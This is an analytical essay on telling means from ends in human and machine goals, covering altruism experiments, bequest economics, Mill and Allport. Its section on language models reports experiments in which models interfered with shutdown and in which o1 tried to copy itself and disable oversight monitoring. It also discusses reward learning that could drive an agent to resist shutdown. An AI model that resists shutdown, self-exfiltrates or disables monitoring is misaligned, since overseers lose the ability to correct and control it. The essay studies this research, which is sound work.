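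Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern with other people in need and other ways of making it easy to leave. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments of this kind. In one of them, however, the experimenters told the students that the shocks would be clearly painful, and even students who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. Batson's group had expected this, since someone can want to help for the other person's sake and want even more to avoid severe pain. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the hypothesis then fits both people who stay and people who leave when helping requires a large sacrifice.

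### What else the helpers might have wanted

The experiment assumes that a student who leaves will soon stop feeling bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (revised 2025) points out that this may be false of someone who feels a lot of empathy. Few people could walk away from their own mother in distress and think no more about it. If the high-empathy students expected to keep feeling bad about Elaine's suffering after they left, helping was their only way to feel better, and a selfish motive would explain the results as well as an unselfish one.

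Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the other person out of their minds. People who felt more empathy were more likely to help even when they expected to forget easily. According to the encyclopedia, this study and Batson's work are a major advance against the view that such helpers only want to end their own distress.

A second selfish explanation is that people help to avoid disapproval, and expect more of it if they seem to feel sympathy but do nothing. Batson's group tested this in two experiments, taking great care to convince some participants that nobody would ever know what they had decided. Among these participants, those with high empathy were still more likely to help than those with low empathy. According to the encyclopedia, two experiments don't settle the matter, but this explanation is much less plausible than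 Batson's.

Others have suggested that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that someone who helps is in a way helping themselves. In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues measured this sense of oneness by asking people which pair of overlapping circles best showed their relationship with a person they might help, and how readily they would call the two of them "we". Their three studies suggested that oneness, not empathy, led people to help. Batson and colleagues replied that the studies had methodological flaws, and found a clear effect of empathy in two experiments designed to avoid them.

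The encyclopedia's more basic objection is that the questions about circles and "we" don't show that people lose track of who is who. A woman of 30 who saves for her own old age is acting selfishly, because she and the old woman are the same person. But someone who feels close to Elaine, or thinks they are alike, still knows that Elaine is someone else. Similarly, people sometimes say that they will "live on" in their children or their town. This may explain why they care what happens after they die, but it doesn't make the town's future a benefit to them unless they really believe they will be there to enjoy it.

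Other selfish explanations include the wish for a reward. Batson has concluded that no known selfish explanation, alone or combined with others, accounts for all the evidence. The encyclopedia doesn't treat this conclusion as established. It says the results seem to go against each selfish explanation that Batson and his colleagues have tested, but some researchers remain unconvinced. It also mentions a possibility that nobody has systematically examined. Many people believe in a God who knows what they do and may punish or reward them, perhaps after death. Participants who believed this wouldn't have thought their decisions were secret, however carefully the experimenters hid them from other people.

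A believer who provides for future generations may have the same sort of motive as the merchant who paid for prayers. A first step would be to test whether people who don't believe in such a God show the same pattern.

Most of the experiments were also small, and many small studies in psychology have failed to replicate. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues announced their plans in advance, tested 680 people online, and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. That makes the link much more secure, but both sides already accepted it and disagreed about why people help more when they feel empathy.

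Batson's results therefore make it likely, but not certain, that some people help for another person's sake. They don't directly test concern for the world after one's death, since Elaine was apparently suffering in the next room. But according to both the most natural selfish explanations and the view that posthumous concern must be instrumental, a concern that seems to be about something else is really about the person's own feelings or reputation. If that is false of a student who could have gone home, there is less reason to assume it about the builder. She might also have a terminal goal that is neither selfish nor altruistic, such as justice, so her case doesn't depend entirely on Batson being right about altruism.

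### Language models that avoid being shut down

Some recent experiments on AI systems raise the same question about means and ends. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports similar behaviour in several of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

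A model might do this because it has a terminal goal of continuing to run. It might treat running as a means to finishing the problems, like the coffee robot. Or it might misunderstand what the user wants, since the user has asked it both to finish and to accept a shutdown that prevents this.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations with a similar set-up. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro under several conditions, with 1,000 runs for each.

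| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| No advance mention, and the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

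The 7% figure overstates the model's defiance, because the researchers counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

In the bottom row, the shutdown came after the problems were finished, when continuing to run could no longer help solve them. Gemini accepted it every time, although it had not been instructed to put shutdown first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. An agent with a strong terminal goal of continuing to run would have had as much reason to resist after finishing as before, so this is good evidence that these models didn't have such a goal.

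The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on. No resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, a model could mildly prefer to keep running but have a much stronger preference for following instructions, in which case it would comply every time. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a mild preference is possible. One way to look for it would be to wait until the model has finished its task, tell it sincerely that the user doesn't mind whether it shuts down, and make shutting down and staying on equally easy. A weak preference could then affect the model's choice, since no instruction would outweigh it.

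The rows about priority support the idea that the models had misunderstood their instructions, and so does Gemini's written reasoning, which often suggested that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers found this suggestion in 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, and in 89% of the failures when the instructions had mentioned a shutdown in advance. If a model thinks it is playing a game, its behaviour may reveal more about how it plays games than about whether it wants to keep running.

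But clearer instructions don't work for every model. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier report on Palisade's experiments, describes instructions that put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but didn't always disappear. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording was less effective than its own, even in its own set-up, which shows that small differences between prompts can matter a lot. Chin reports that Grok 4 interfered about 90% of the time despite a strongly worded instruction, which is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

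The other two explanations are largely compatible. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models had inferred that staying on would help them finish, but prioritised explicit instructions when they got them. Another participant agreed that such reasoning about a particular task could explain the results, but denied that the results were evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. On either account, the model treats staying on as a means to finishing the task. The ambiguity explains why it prioritised finishing the task over allowing the shutdown.

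Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. The models may fear death, or they may value running only as a means to finish their task, which they could still do later if they were going to run again. Repeating the warning after a model has finished its task would help separate these explanations. If the word "never" still made a difference, the unfinished task couldn't be the reason.

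Chin describes another experiment, by Apollo Research, which removes the further goal instead of securing it. Researchers gave OpenAI's o1 a goal with strong instructions to pursue it, and let it learn from messages that a new model would soon replace it. o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable the system monitoring it in about 5%. Without the strong instructions, attempts to disable oversight fell below 1%. Most of this behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the goal the researchers supplied. The rest might reflect some other goal or occasional mistakes, and a rate that low provides little evidence for either.

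Chin concludes that none of these experiments demonstrates a survival drive like an animal's, which seems right. He also makes the stronger claim that the behaviour doesn't stem from survival instincts. For the models that Google DeepMind tested, there is direct evidence against a strong survival drive. For a model like Grok 4, which kept interfering despite clear instructions, the decisive test would be to let it finish its task before shutting it down and see whether it still interferes. Rates of interference differ so much between models that results from 2025 are a poor guide to later models.

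Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which language models acted to preserve other models as well as themselves, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also mention the possibility of "AI solidarity".

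This is close to the question about the maximizer and its successor, and the same two guarantees would help. Experimenters could first guarantee that another model will survive, to check that the first model is acting to secure that survival. They could then guarantee that the other model's work will continue without it, and see whether the first model still protects it. If so, the work can't be the whole reason. But a model that had learned to imitate protective people would probably pass both tests too, because a person who cared about someone else would behave the same way.

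## Infer goals from recorded choices: reward learning and bequests

The psychologists who showed students a recording of Elaine and the researchers who warned language models about a shutdown changed the situation and watched what happened. Often nobody can do that, and the only evidence is a record of past choices. Software that learns what people want usually works from such records, as do economists who study why people leave money when they die.

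*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching her choose. She picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

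If Alice picks vegetables every night for a year under the same conditions, the assistant can be more confident that she will pick them tomorrow, but it still can't tell why. It would learn more from a night when the ice cream was just as healthy. The record may not include such a night, because Alice didn't arrange her dinners to test her motives.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, which trains software agents with numerical rewards, distinguishes the *reward* of a state from its *value*. The reward is what the state is worth in itself, and the value also counts the rewards expected to follow. If Alice hates vegetables but wants to be healthy, eating vegetables has a low reward but a high value for her. A state that someone wants purely as a means has value but no reward of its own.

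Marklund and colleagues judge an agent by the average reward it earns per step in the long run. They define the value of a state as

V(state) = expected sum, over all steps from then on, of [reward at that step − best possible average reward]

assuming that the agent acts in the best way from then on. So value measures how much better or worse it is to start from one state than from another. (To make the sum settle on a definite figure, they discount later steps slightly and then let the discount shrink towards nothing.)

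A learner *conflates* reward and value if the reward function it arrives at is a mixture of the two:

c × learned reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The constants c, which must be positive, and k only allow for a different scale and zero point. The important number is β, the degree of conflation, which is more than 0 and at most 1. If β is 0.1, the mixture is nine parts reward to one part value. If β is 1, the learner treats value as if it were reward.

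### How a learner mistakes value for reward

One common way to teach software what people want is to show someone two short sequences of events and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people tend to choose the sequence with the higher total reward. But people also think about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between two stretches of a chess game. She may often prefer the one in which she captures the queen, but only because she expects this to help her win. Software that ignores her expectations will treat capturing queens as something she values for its own sake.

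Marklund and Van Roy propose that people score a sequence by adding the rewards within it to their own estimate of the value of the state it ends in. That estimate may be wrong.

Marklund and colleagues work out what the standard method learns from people who choose in this way. Suppose that each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, one leading to state A and the other to state B. The person compares

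reward(start) + V(A) with reward(start) + V(B).

The starting state's reward appears on both sides and cancels out, so her choice depends only on the difference between V(A) and V(B). The learner models her as comparing the rewards of the states themselves. The starting state cancels out there too, so in this model her choice depends only on the difference between reward(A) and reward(B). To match how often she chooses each state, the learner has to make the two differences equal. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward will equal the value plus a constant, which means β is 1.

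No other method could find her rewards from these comparisons alone, because the rewards cancel out before she chooses. With longer sequences, the standard method learns some mixture of reward and value.

### Three states and a small mistake

A learner that rewards an agent for useful steps might seem to be doing no harm, since those steps lead to the goal. Marklund and colleagues use a very small example to show that the harm can be severe. It has three states:

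- a common state, with a reward of 0;
- a middle state, which is the instrumental goal and has a reward of −1;
- a terminal goal, with a large reward, M.

In the first two states, the agent can try to move on or stay where it is. Each attempt to leave the common state has only a small probability of success. A move from the middle state always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent goes straight back to the common state.

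Suppose M is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01. The figures below are calculated from the paper's set-up; the paper does not report them. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the terminal goal. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19, so the agent averages 19/102, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best it can do. The worst policy is to stay in the middle state forever, earning −1 at every step.

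Now suppose the learner infers a reward of 1 for the middle state, instead of the true −1, and gets the other two right. This corresponds to a β of about 0.10. Under the inferred rewards, a full round is worth (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state is worth 1 per step. An agent trained on these rewards will go to the middle state and stay there, earning a true reward of −1 at every step.

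The learner still rates the terminal goal twenty times as highly as the middle state, but the agent can have the middle state at every step and the terminal goal only once in 102 steps. Any credit above about 0.2 for the middle state would keep the agent there.

The same mistake does no harm if the common state is easier to leave. With a 1/15 chance of success, a round takes 17 steps. By the learner's figures, moving on is worth 21/17, or about 1.24, per step, compared with 1 for staying. So the agent keeps moving and actually earns 19/17, or about 1.12, per step.

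Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of conflation, however small, will get the agent stuck if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They also prove that a learner that treats value as reward outright gets the agent stuck under much milder conditions, including those of the 1/15 version. In that version, if we set the common state's value at 0, the middle state's value is about 16.8 and the terminal goal's is about 18.9. To this learner, staying in the middle state then seems to be worth about 16.8 a step, against about 2.1 for going round.

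The theorems cover only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding step is easy to repeat. They describe an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using rewards learned from people. The agent needed to use a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. It stayed at the top rung because it could keep collecting the learned reward for being there, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

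They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. Software that learned from transcripts of such sessions might reward the one-minute successes. A cured patient stops coming, so the software could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

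A similar mistake could affect shutdown. Suppose someone wants an agent to switch itself off, and wants this for its own sake. The steps towards switching off then have instrumental value, and a learner that mistakes this for terminal value will reward the steps themselves. The agent may then resist shutdown so that it can keep taking those steps.

### What a person believes

We can sometimes recover what people want from their choices if we also know what they expect to happen. In the version of the example with a 0.01 chance of success, the values of the three states are about 0, 18.6 and 19.8. To find how much of a state's value is its own reward, subtract the value of whatever the person expects to come next:

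- common state: 0 − (0.01 × 18.6) = −0.2
- middle state: 18.6 − 19.8 = −1.2
- terminal goal: 19.8 − 0 = 19.8

These are the true rewards, 0, −1 and 20, less the average of about 0.2 that the definition of value subtracts from each.

The calculation has to use the person's beliefs, even when they are false. Marklund and Van Roy describe someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. She mistakenly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a path that leads left. An observer who assumes she knows that the grid doesn't wrap round will conclude that she wants something at the left edge. Similarly, a historian who had never heard of purgatory might conclude that the merchant who paid for prayers just liked the thought of monks praying.

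Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner with the right kind of comparisons needn't know these beliefs in advance, because it can estimate the person's rewards and her expectations together. They prove that any pair of reward and value functions that fits all her choices gets her rewards right. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent her preferences about the whole future, and that she prefers one short sequence to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it.

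Some of the necessary comparisons are between sequences that end in the same state. They apply the substitution test to recorded choices. The value of the shared end state cancels out, so any preference must come from the rewards along the way. If two dinners would leave Alice equally healthy and she still picks the one with vegetables, she likes vegetables.

The second assumption limits how far the proof applies to concern about the world after one's death. It requires that what happens in the short sequence makes only a temporary difference to the long-run future as the person imagines it. A chess move may meet this condition. But someone who gives money to save a species from extinction thinks her gift will make a permanent difference, so the proof doesn't cover her.

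### Means and ends in language models' preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for instrumental goals in the choices of language models. They asked each of 23 models many questions about which of two outcomes it preferred, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and fitted a utility function to its answers. Larger models' choices fitted a single utility function better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

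The test for instrumental goals used 20 short stories, each with two possible starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If a model cares only about the endings, its utilities for the starting states should follow from these chances and its utilities for the endings. If the good ending is worth 10 to it and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. If the model instead rated the first starting state at 9 and the other three states as before, no pair of rewards for the endings would fit all four ratings exactly.

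Mazeika and colleagues measured how far each model's ratings were from the best fit of this kind. The gap shrank substantially as models got larger. As a control, they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that, for example, working hard made a promotion less likely, and the gap was much bigger. They conclude that language models value some outcomes as means to an end.

The fit was worse with the wrong probabilities in the control, so the good fit isn't automatic. But this doesn't show that the models value hard work *because* they expect it to lead to promotion. A model that had learned from human writing that hard work is good and promotion is better might give the same ratings. An agent that valued hard work only as a means would rate it lower on learning that it made promotion less likely, just as the agent in Yudkowsky's example would stop wanting to give its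 sister penicillin. One could test this by convincing a model that the probabilities have changed and seeing whether its ratings change with them.

There is also some doubt about whether the ratings describe stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter for both orders of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a test that doesn't allow it, and average the answers over both orders. In support of this, they found that the averaged answers fitted a utility function much better. The ratings also hardly changed when they translated or reworded the questions.

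In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote six variations on each, three with less of whatever made it attractive and three with more. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

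| Model | Comparisons in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Each comparison in the table covers all seven versions, and a single drop from one version to the next counts as a failure. A model that chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% would count as incoherent, so the figures may understate the models' coherence. Still, the largest model did worse than the middle one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that coherence grows with scale. All three models did better when they were allowed to reason first.

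Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these utility functions guide action, as utility functions are supposed to. They first repeated the preference questions with seven models and got coherent answers, which a fitted utility function could predict about 94% of the time. They then gave the same models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

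Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had offered. They preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, since they tended to do worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. Perhaps they didn't believe that anyone would really pay for the outcomes they liked. But if a model won't write a better essay to get something, its stated preference for that thing is weak evidence that the thing is one of its goals, terminal or instrumental.

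Neither of these later studies repeated the test with two starting states and two endings, so they don't directly contradict its result. But they weaken the case for treating the ratings that result is based on as goals.

Language models' answers may also be an unreliable guide to what *people* want. An assistant like Alice's might ask a language model how much she would pay for a hotel room, then use the answers to work out a utility function for her. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers from six models, using flights, flats and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An assistant that relied on these answers would have trouble working out what Alice preferred, let alone why she preferred it.

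### Why people leave money behind

Wills and estates are the largest record of choices that affect the world after the chooser's death. Economists have four main explanations of why people die with money, and each predicts that the amount depends on something different. So not every bequest is evidence that someone cared what happened after they died.

| Explanation | What should affect the bequest |
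|---|---|
| Care for the heirs | how much the heirs need |
| Warm glow | the satisfaction of giving, whatever the heirs need |
| Payment for attention | how the heirs behave while the person is alive |
| Savings left over by accident | how much the person fears a long life or expensive illness |

The last is the simplest. A woman of 75 doesn't know whether she will die at 80 or at 100, so she holds on to her savings. If she dies at 80, her heirs get whatever is left, even if she never thought about them.

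If parents save in order to leave money to their children, they should spend their wealth more slowly in old age than childless people do. The economist Michael Hurd tested this in work published in 1987 and found that parents spent theirs faster, even after allowing for differences in initial income and wealth. In 1989 he estimated the strength of the bequest motive with a model of how people spend over their lifetimes, and found an effect that was statistically significant but too small to matter much.

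Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, questioned the comparison. Some parents may not want to leave anything, and some childless people may want to provide for a niece or a charity. If so, both of Hurd's groups contain people who save for their heirs and people who don't, and comparing them will hide the motive. Kopczuk and Lupton instead used spending figures to sort people into two groups. They studied roughly 1,575 single retirees from a survey of elderly Americans born in 1923 or earlier.

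These people's average wealth fell from about $182,000 in 1995 to $168,000 in 2000, in 1996 dollars, so they were spending slightly more than they earned. This is little help in telling whether they wanted to leave money, because Hurd had already shown that such a wish may only slow the fall in wealth. Kopczuk and Lupton therefore compared how much people spent with what a model predicted, given their wealth, income and chances of living longer.

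They estimate that about three-quarters of the group had a bequest motive, and that it led those people to spend about 25% less on average. Having children made the motive only slightly more likely. They also estimate that single people aged 70 and over will leave 78% of their wealth to others, and that 53% of this is due to the bequest motive. So out of every $100, they would leave about $41 because they want to and $37 by accident, and spend the other $22.

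But this method detects any wish to hold wealth for reasons other than spending it. Kopczuk and Lupton acknowledge that it can't distinguish a wish to leave money from a wish for the status that wealth brings. Fear of medical bills could also make people spend less, but Kopczuk and Lupton give several reasons to think this has little effect on their results. For example, people with private health insurance were no less likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive. And among people with similar incomes, wealth and expected medical costs, those whose spending suggested a bequest motive also said they were more likely to leave a bequest.

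### Insurance and two imaginary boxes

Insurance purchases are another way to tell whether people save for themselves or for others. An annuity pays someone an income for life in return for a lump sum. A person who saves only because she might live to 100 should find this attractive, since it guarantees her an income at that age. Yet few retired people buy annuities or insurance against the cost of long-term care.

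In *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (2018), Lee Lockwood tried to explain both their saving and their reluctance to insure. He found that models in which people care only about their own spending fit these choices badly, while models in which people also want to leave money, and want this more as they get richer, fit them well. This is because savings can serve two purposes. If the woman lives to 100, she will need the money, and if she dies at 80, her heirs will get it. Someone who cares about her heirs can therefore keep her savings and go without insurance, whereas someone who doesn't has more reason to insure, because she loses the benefit of any savings she dies with.

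This makes the division between planned and accidental bequests less clear than it appears from Kopczuk and Lupton's percentages. On Lockwood's account, a person may keep a dollar in the bank for both reasons, just as the woman who swam each morning did so for both pleasure and health. People may also avoid annuities because they are expensive or hard to understand, or because they distrust the company, in which case their saving would need another explanation.

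In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (2011), John Ameriks and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary prize between two locked boxes. Money in one box could pay only for their own long-term care, and money in the other could go only to their heirs. People with ordinary savings don't have to make this choice, because they can use the money for either purpose. Ameriks and colleagues combined the answers with a model of saving and found that many people strongly wanted to avoid depending on publicly funded care, and that the wish to leave money was common well into the middle class. The weakness of the method is that the choices involved no real money.

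In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (2025), Mariacristina De Nardi and colleagues estimate that medical costs are an important reason for saving among single people with middle incomes, and that the wish to leave money matters more for couples and for single people with high incomes.

### Attention, need and the size of the gift

Even a deliberate bequest may be a means to something in the giver's own life. In *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) propose that parents influence their children by making each child's share depend on how the child treats them. To test this, they looked at how often grown children visited or telephoned their elderly parents. Children with siblings were in touch more often when their parents had more wealth to bequeath. A parent's pension, which stops at death, didn't have this effect. The effect of bequeathable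 wealth also didn't appear among only children, as one would expect if parents can more credibly threaten to disinherit a child when they have another child to leave the money to. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that bequests are often a form of payment for children's attention.

Like the man with the nephews, a parent who wanted only the visits wouldn't care whether the money ever arrived. But the visits don't prove that the parents wanted nothing else. A mother can want to see her daughter and also want her to be comfortable after the mother dies. The visits could also cause the saving, rather than result from it, if parents of attentive children save more for them out of gratitude.

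A parent who cares about her children's welfare should consider their needs. Suppose a mother has $100,000 to leave, one child has $300,000 and the other has $360,000. If she wants them to be equally well off, she should leave $80,000 to the first and $20,000 to the second, so that each ends up with $380,000. Kopczuk and Lupton describe two tests of the theory that parents give out of concern for their children's welfare. Mark Wilhelm compared American estate records with the tax returns of parents and children, and found that bequests didn't compensate for differences in income as the theory predicts. Joseph Altonji and colleagues found that when a child's long-term income rose, parents didn't adjust their gifts during life as the theory requires, and took this as a strong rejection of the theory.

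Kopczuk and Lupton's own estimates were consistent with people leaving money both because they care about their heirs and to pay them for attention, but neither result was significant. In line with earlier work, they conclude that the wish to die with money is largely "egoistic".

That word can easily mislead a reader who is asking about terminal goals. In Kopczuk and Lupton's model, a person maximizes

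(satisfaction from spending while alive) + (satisfaction from the amount left at death).

They call the second part egoistic because it depends only on the amount, not on how well off the heirs are or what they do. At least three people would fit this formula. One enjoys thinking about the gift and would be just as happy falsely believing that the money was safe. Another wants her children to have the money, and thinks it fair to divide it equally whatever they earn. The third wants there to be a family fortune with his name on it. Only the first wants a warm glow. The other two want something to happen after their deaths, though what the third wants is partly about himself.

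The failure of the welfare theory doesn't rule out the second person either. In the theory that Wilhelm and Altonji tested, a parent wants to bring her children's standards of living closer together. But a mother might leave equal shares because she wants her children to stay on good terms, or because she thinks it would be unjust to give less to the one who worked harder. She may even keep her money until she dies, although giving it earlier would have saved tax, because she is afraid of needing it. An economist who compared her will with her children's incomes would find no sign that she cared about her children.

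The evidence makes it hard to believe that all bequests are accidents, and some of it suggests that people leave money in return for attention. Economists can't yet say how much of the rest is warm glow and how much is a wish for the heirs to have the money, because both motives predict the same savings, insurance and wills. The choice faced by the father who had to pick between a comforting lie and his children's welfare would distinguish the two motives, but estate records don't contain choices like that.

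## Check whether a means has become an end

One of the retired people in the economists' surveys may have started saving at twenty because he feared poverty. At eighty he is rich and still saves. He may still fear poverty, but he may also be saving out of habit, or he may have come to want the money for itself. Mistaking a goal's history for its present role is probably the most common error in classifying goals. People make this error about posthumous concern when they say, for example, that parents who plan for their grandchildren are really trying to spread their genes.

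### Mill's miser

John Stuart Mill observes in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its only worth is in what it will buy. Yet some people want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire keeps growing as their desires for the things it could buy fade. If they wanted money only for what it buys, they should want it less as they lose interest in buying things.

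Mill explains the change by association. We get so used to money bringing us what we want that we come to want money for itself. He thinks the same happens with power and fame, which attract us mainly because they help us get other things. It also happens with virtue, which people at first want only because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain.

Mill also believes that people desire only happiness as an end, so he has to say that the miser desires money as *part* of his happiness. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore objects that Mill has defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and that coins can't be part of a feeling. He accuses Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends that Mill's own theory rests on. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) describes a more charitable reading,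 on which we still desire only happiness for itself, and Mill doesn't mean quite literally that virtue becomes part of it. Mill does say that merely possessing the money makes the miser happy, or that the miser thinks it would.

If that pleasure is all the miser wants, though, the money is still a means, even though it now pleases him directly instead of through what it buys. We could test a miser by offering him a choice like the dying father's, between a full strongbox that he will believe is empty and an empty one that he will believe is full. If he picks the full one, he wants the money itself and not only the pleasure it gives him.

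### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued more generally that adult motives stop depending on the earlier ones they grew out of, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He accepted that the two are connected, but wrote that "whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." He was arguing against colleagues who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts, so that a collector of bric-a-brac and a kindly old philanthropist both drew their energy from the parental instinct.

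One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a mother who didn't want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and what the neighbours will say, and because he might support her in old age. She comes to love him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, yet she sticks by him. None of her original reasons still supports doing so, and some now count against it.

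Allport's experimental evidence is less convincing. In one study, an experimenter put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Other rats learned a task because they were hungry and often kept performing it when they were full. People whose employers had paid them extra to work faster kept up the pace when the extra pay stopped. These cases show that behaviour can continue after its original purpose is gone, but not that the rats had come to want clean ears for their own sake. Allport tends to count such habits together with new ends like the mother's.

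The psychologist William McDougall had already raised a good objection to such theories. He asked why, if means could turn into motives, skills we practise every day for decades, like walking and dressing, don't acquire more and more driving force. Allport answered that only unfinished skills have this power. A learner driver is eager to master driving, but once she has done so it becomes a way of getting about. Some interests last because nobody ever completes them. This fits the miser, whose pile can always be bigger, but it fits the banker less well, since he doesn't seem to long to improve his seamanship.

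Practice isn't enough to turn a means into an end. Plenty of people do a job for thirty years without growing to love it, and others love an activity the first time they try it. So we can't tell whether a means has become an end from how long someone has pursued it.

### What evolution explains about parents

Evolution is the oldest part of any human goal's history. Anger, for example, exists because angry ancestors left more descendants, but this fact isn't stored anywhere in an angry man's brain. In his essay *Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky describes how people hear that the evolutionary purpose of anger is to increase genetic fitness, shorten this to "the purpose of anger is reproduction", and end up thinking that an angry man is subconsciously trying to have children. He compares this to a toaster, whose designer intended it to make toast. That intention is a fact about the designer,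 and the toaster won't change shape if someone tries to force a whole loaf into it.

The same is true of parental love. It arose because parents who cared for their children passed on more genes, but it doesn't follow that parents want their children to be well *in order to* pass on genes. Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* points out that mothers also love their adopted children.

*An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* describes some experimental evidence too. Researchers asked Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of children of various ages and estimate which would cause a parent the greatest sense of loss. The estimates rose with age until just before adolescence and then fell. They followed the reproductive potential of Canadians at each age fairly closely, but followed that of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people in Africa, almost perfectly.

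The grief in the study fits !Kung conditions better than Canadian ones, which suggests that natural selection shaped the strength of the feeling long ago, when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. If Canadian parents were working out their chances of having grandchildren, their grief should fit Canadian conditions best. *Intensity of Grief and Reproductive Value* (1989) treats the ages of parent and child as cues that might regulate how much a parent grieves, and a parent can respond to such cues without thinking about reproduction. The participants only imagined grief, however, so the result is suggestive at best.

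A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, rightly objected that strongly wanting to distinguish evolved functions from present motives doesn't give us the evidence to do so. But that evidence is often easy to get. Suppose a couple learn that their young daughter is infertile. If they wanted her to be well only for the sake of their genes, they should now lose interest in her, but hardly any parents would.

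Some theories do place such a purpose in the mind. *Response to Buller* addresses the complaint that evolutionary psychologists deny that people have a single unconscious motive to spread their genes, but often assume several unconscious motives concerned with social competition and reproductive success. Such a theory might be right about some behaviour, but it is a claim about what is in people's heads, so it needs evidence beyond the evolutionary story.

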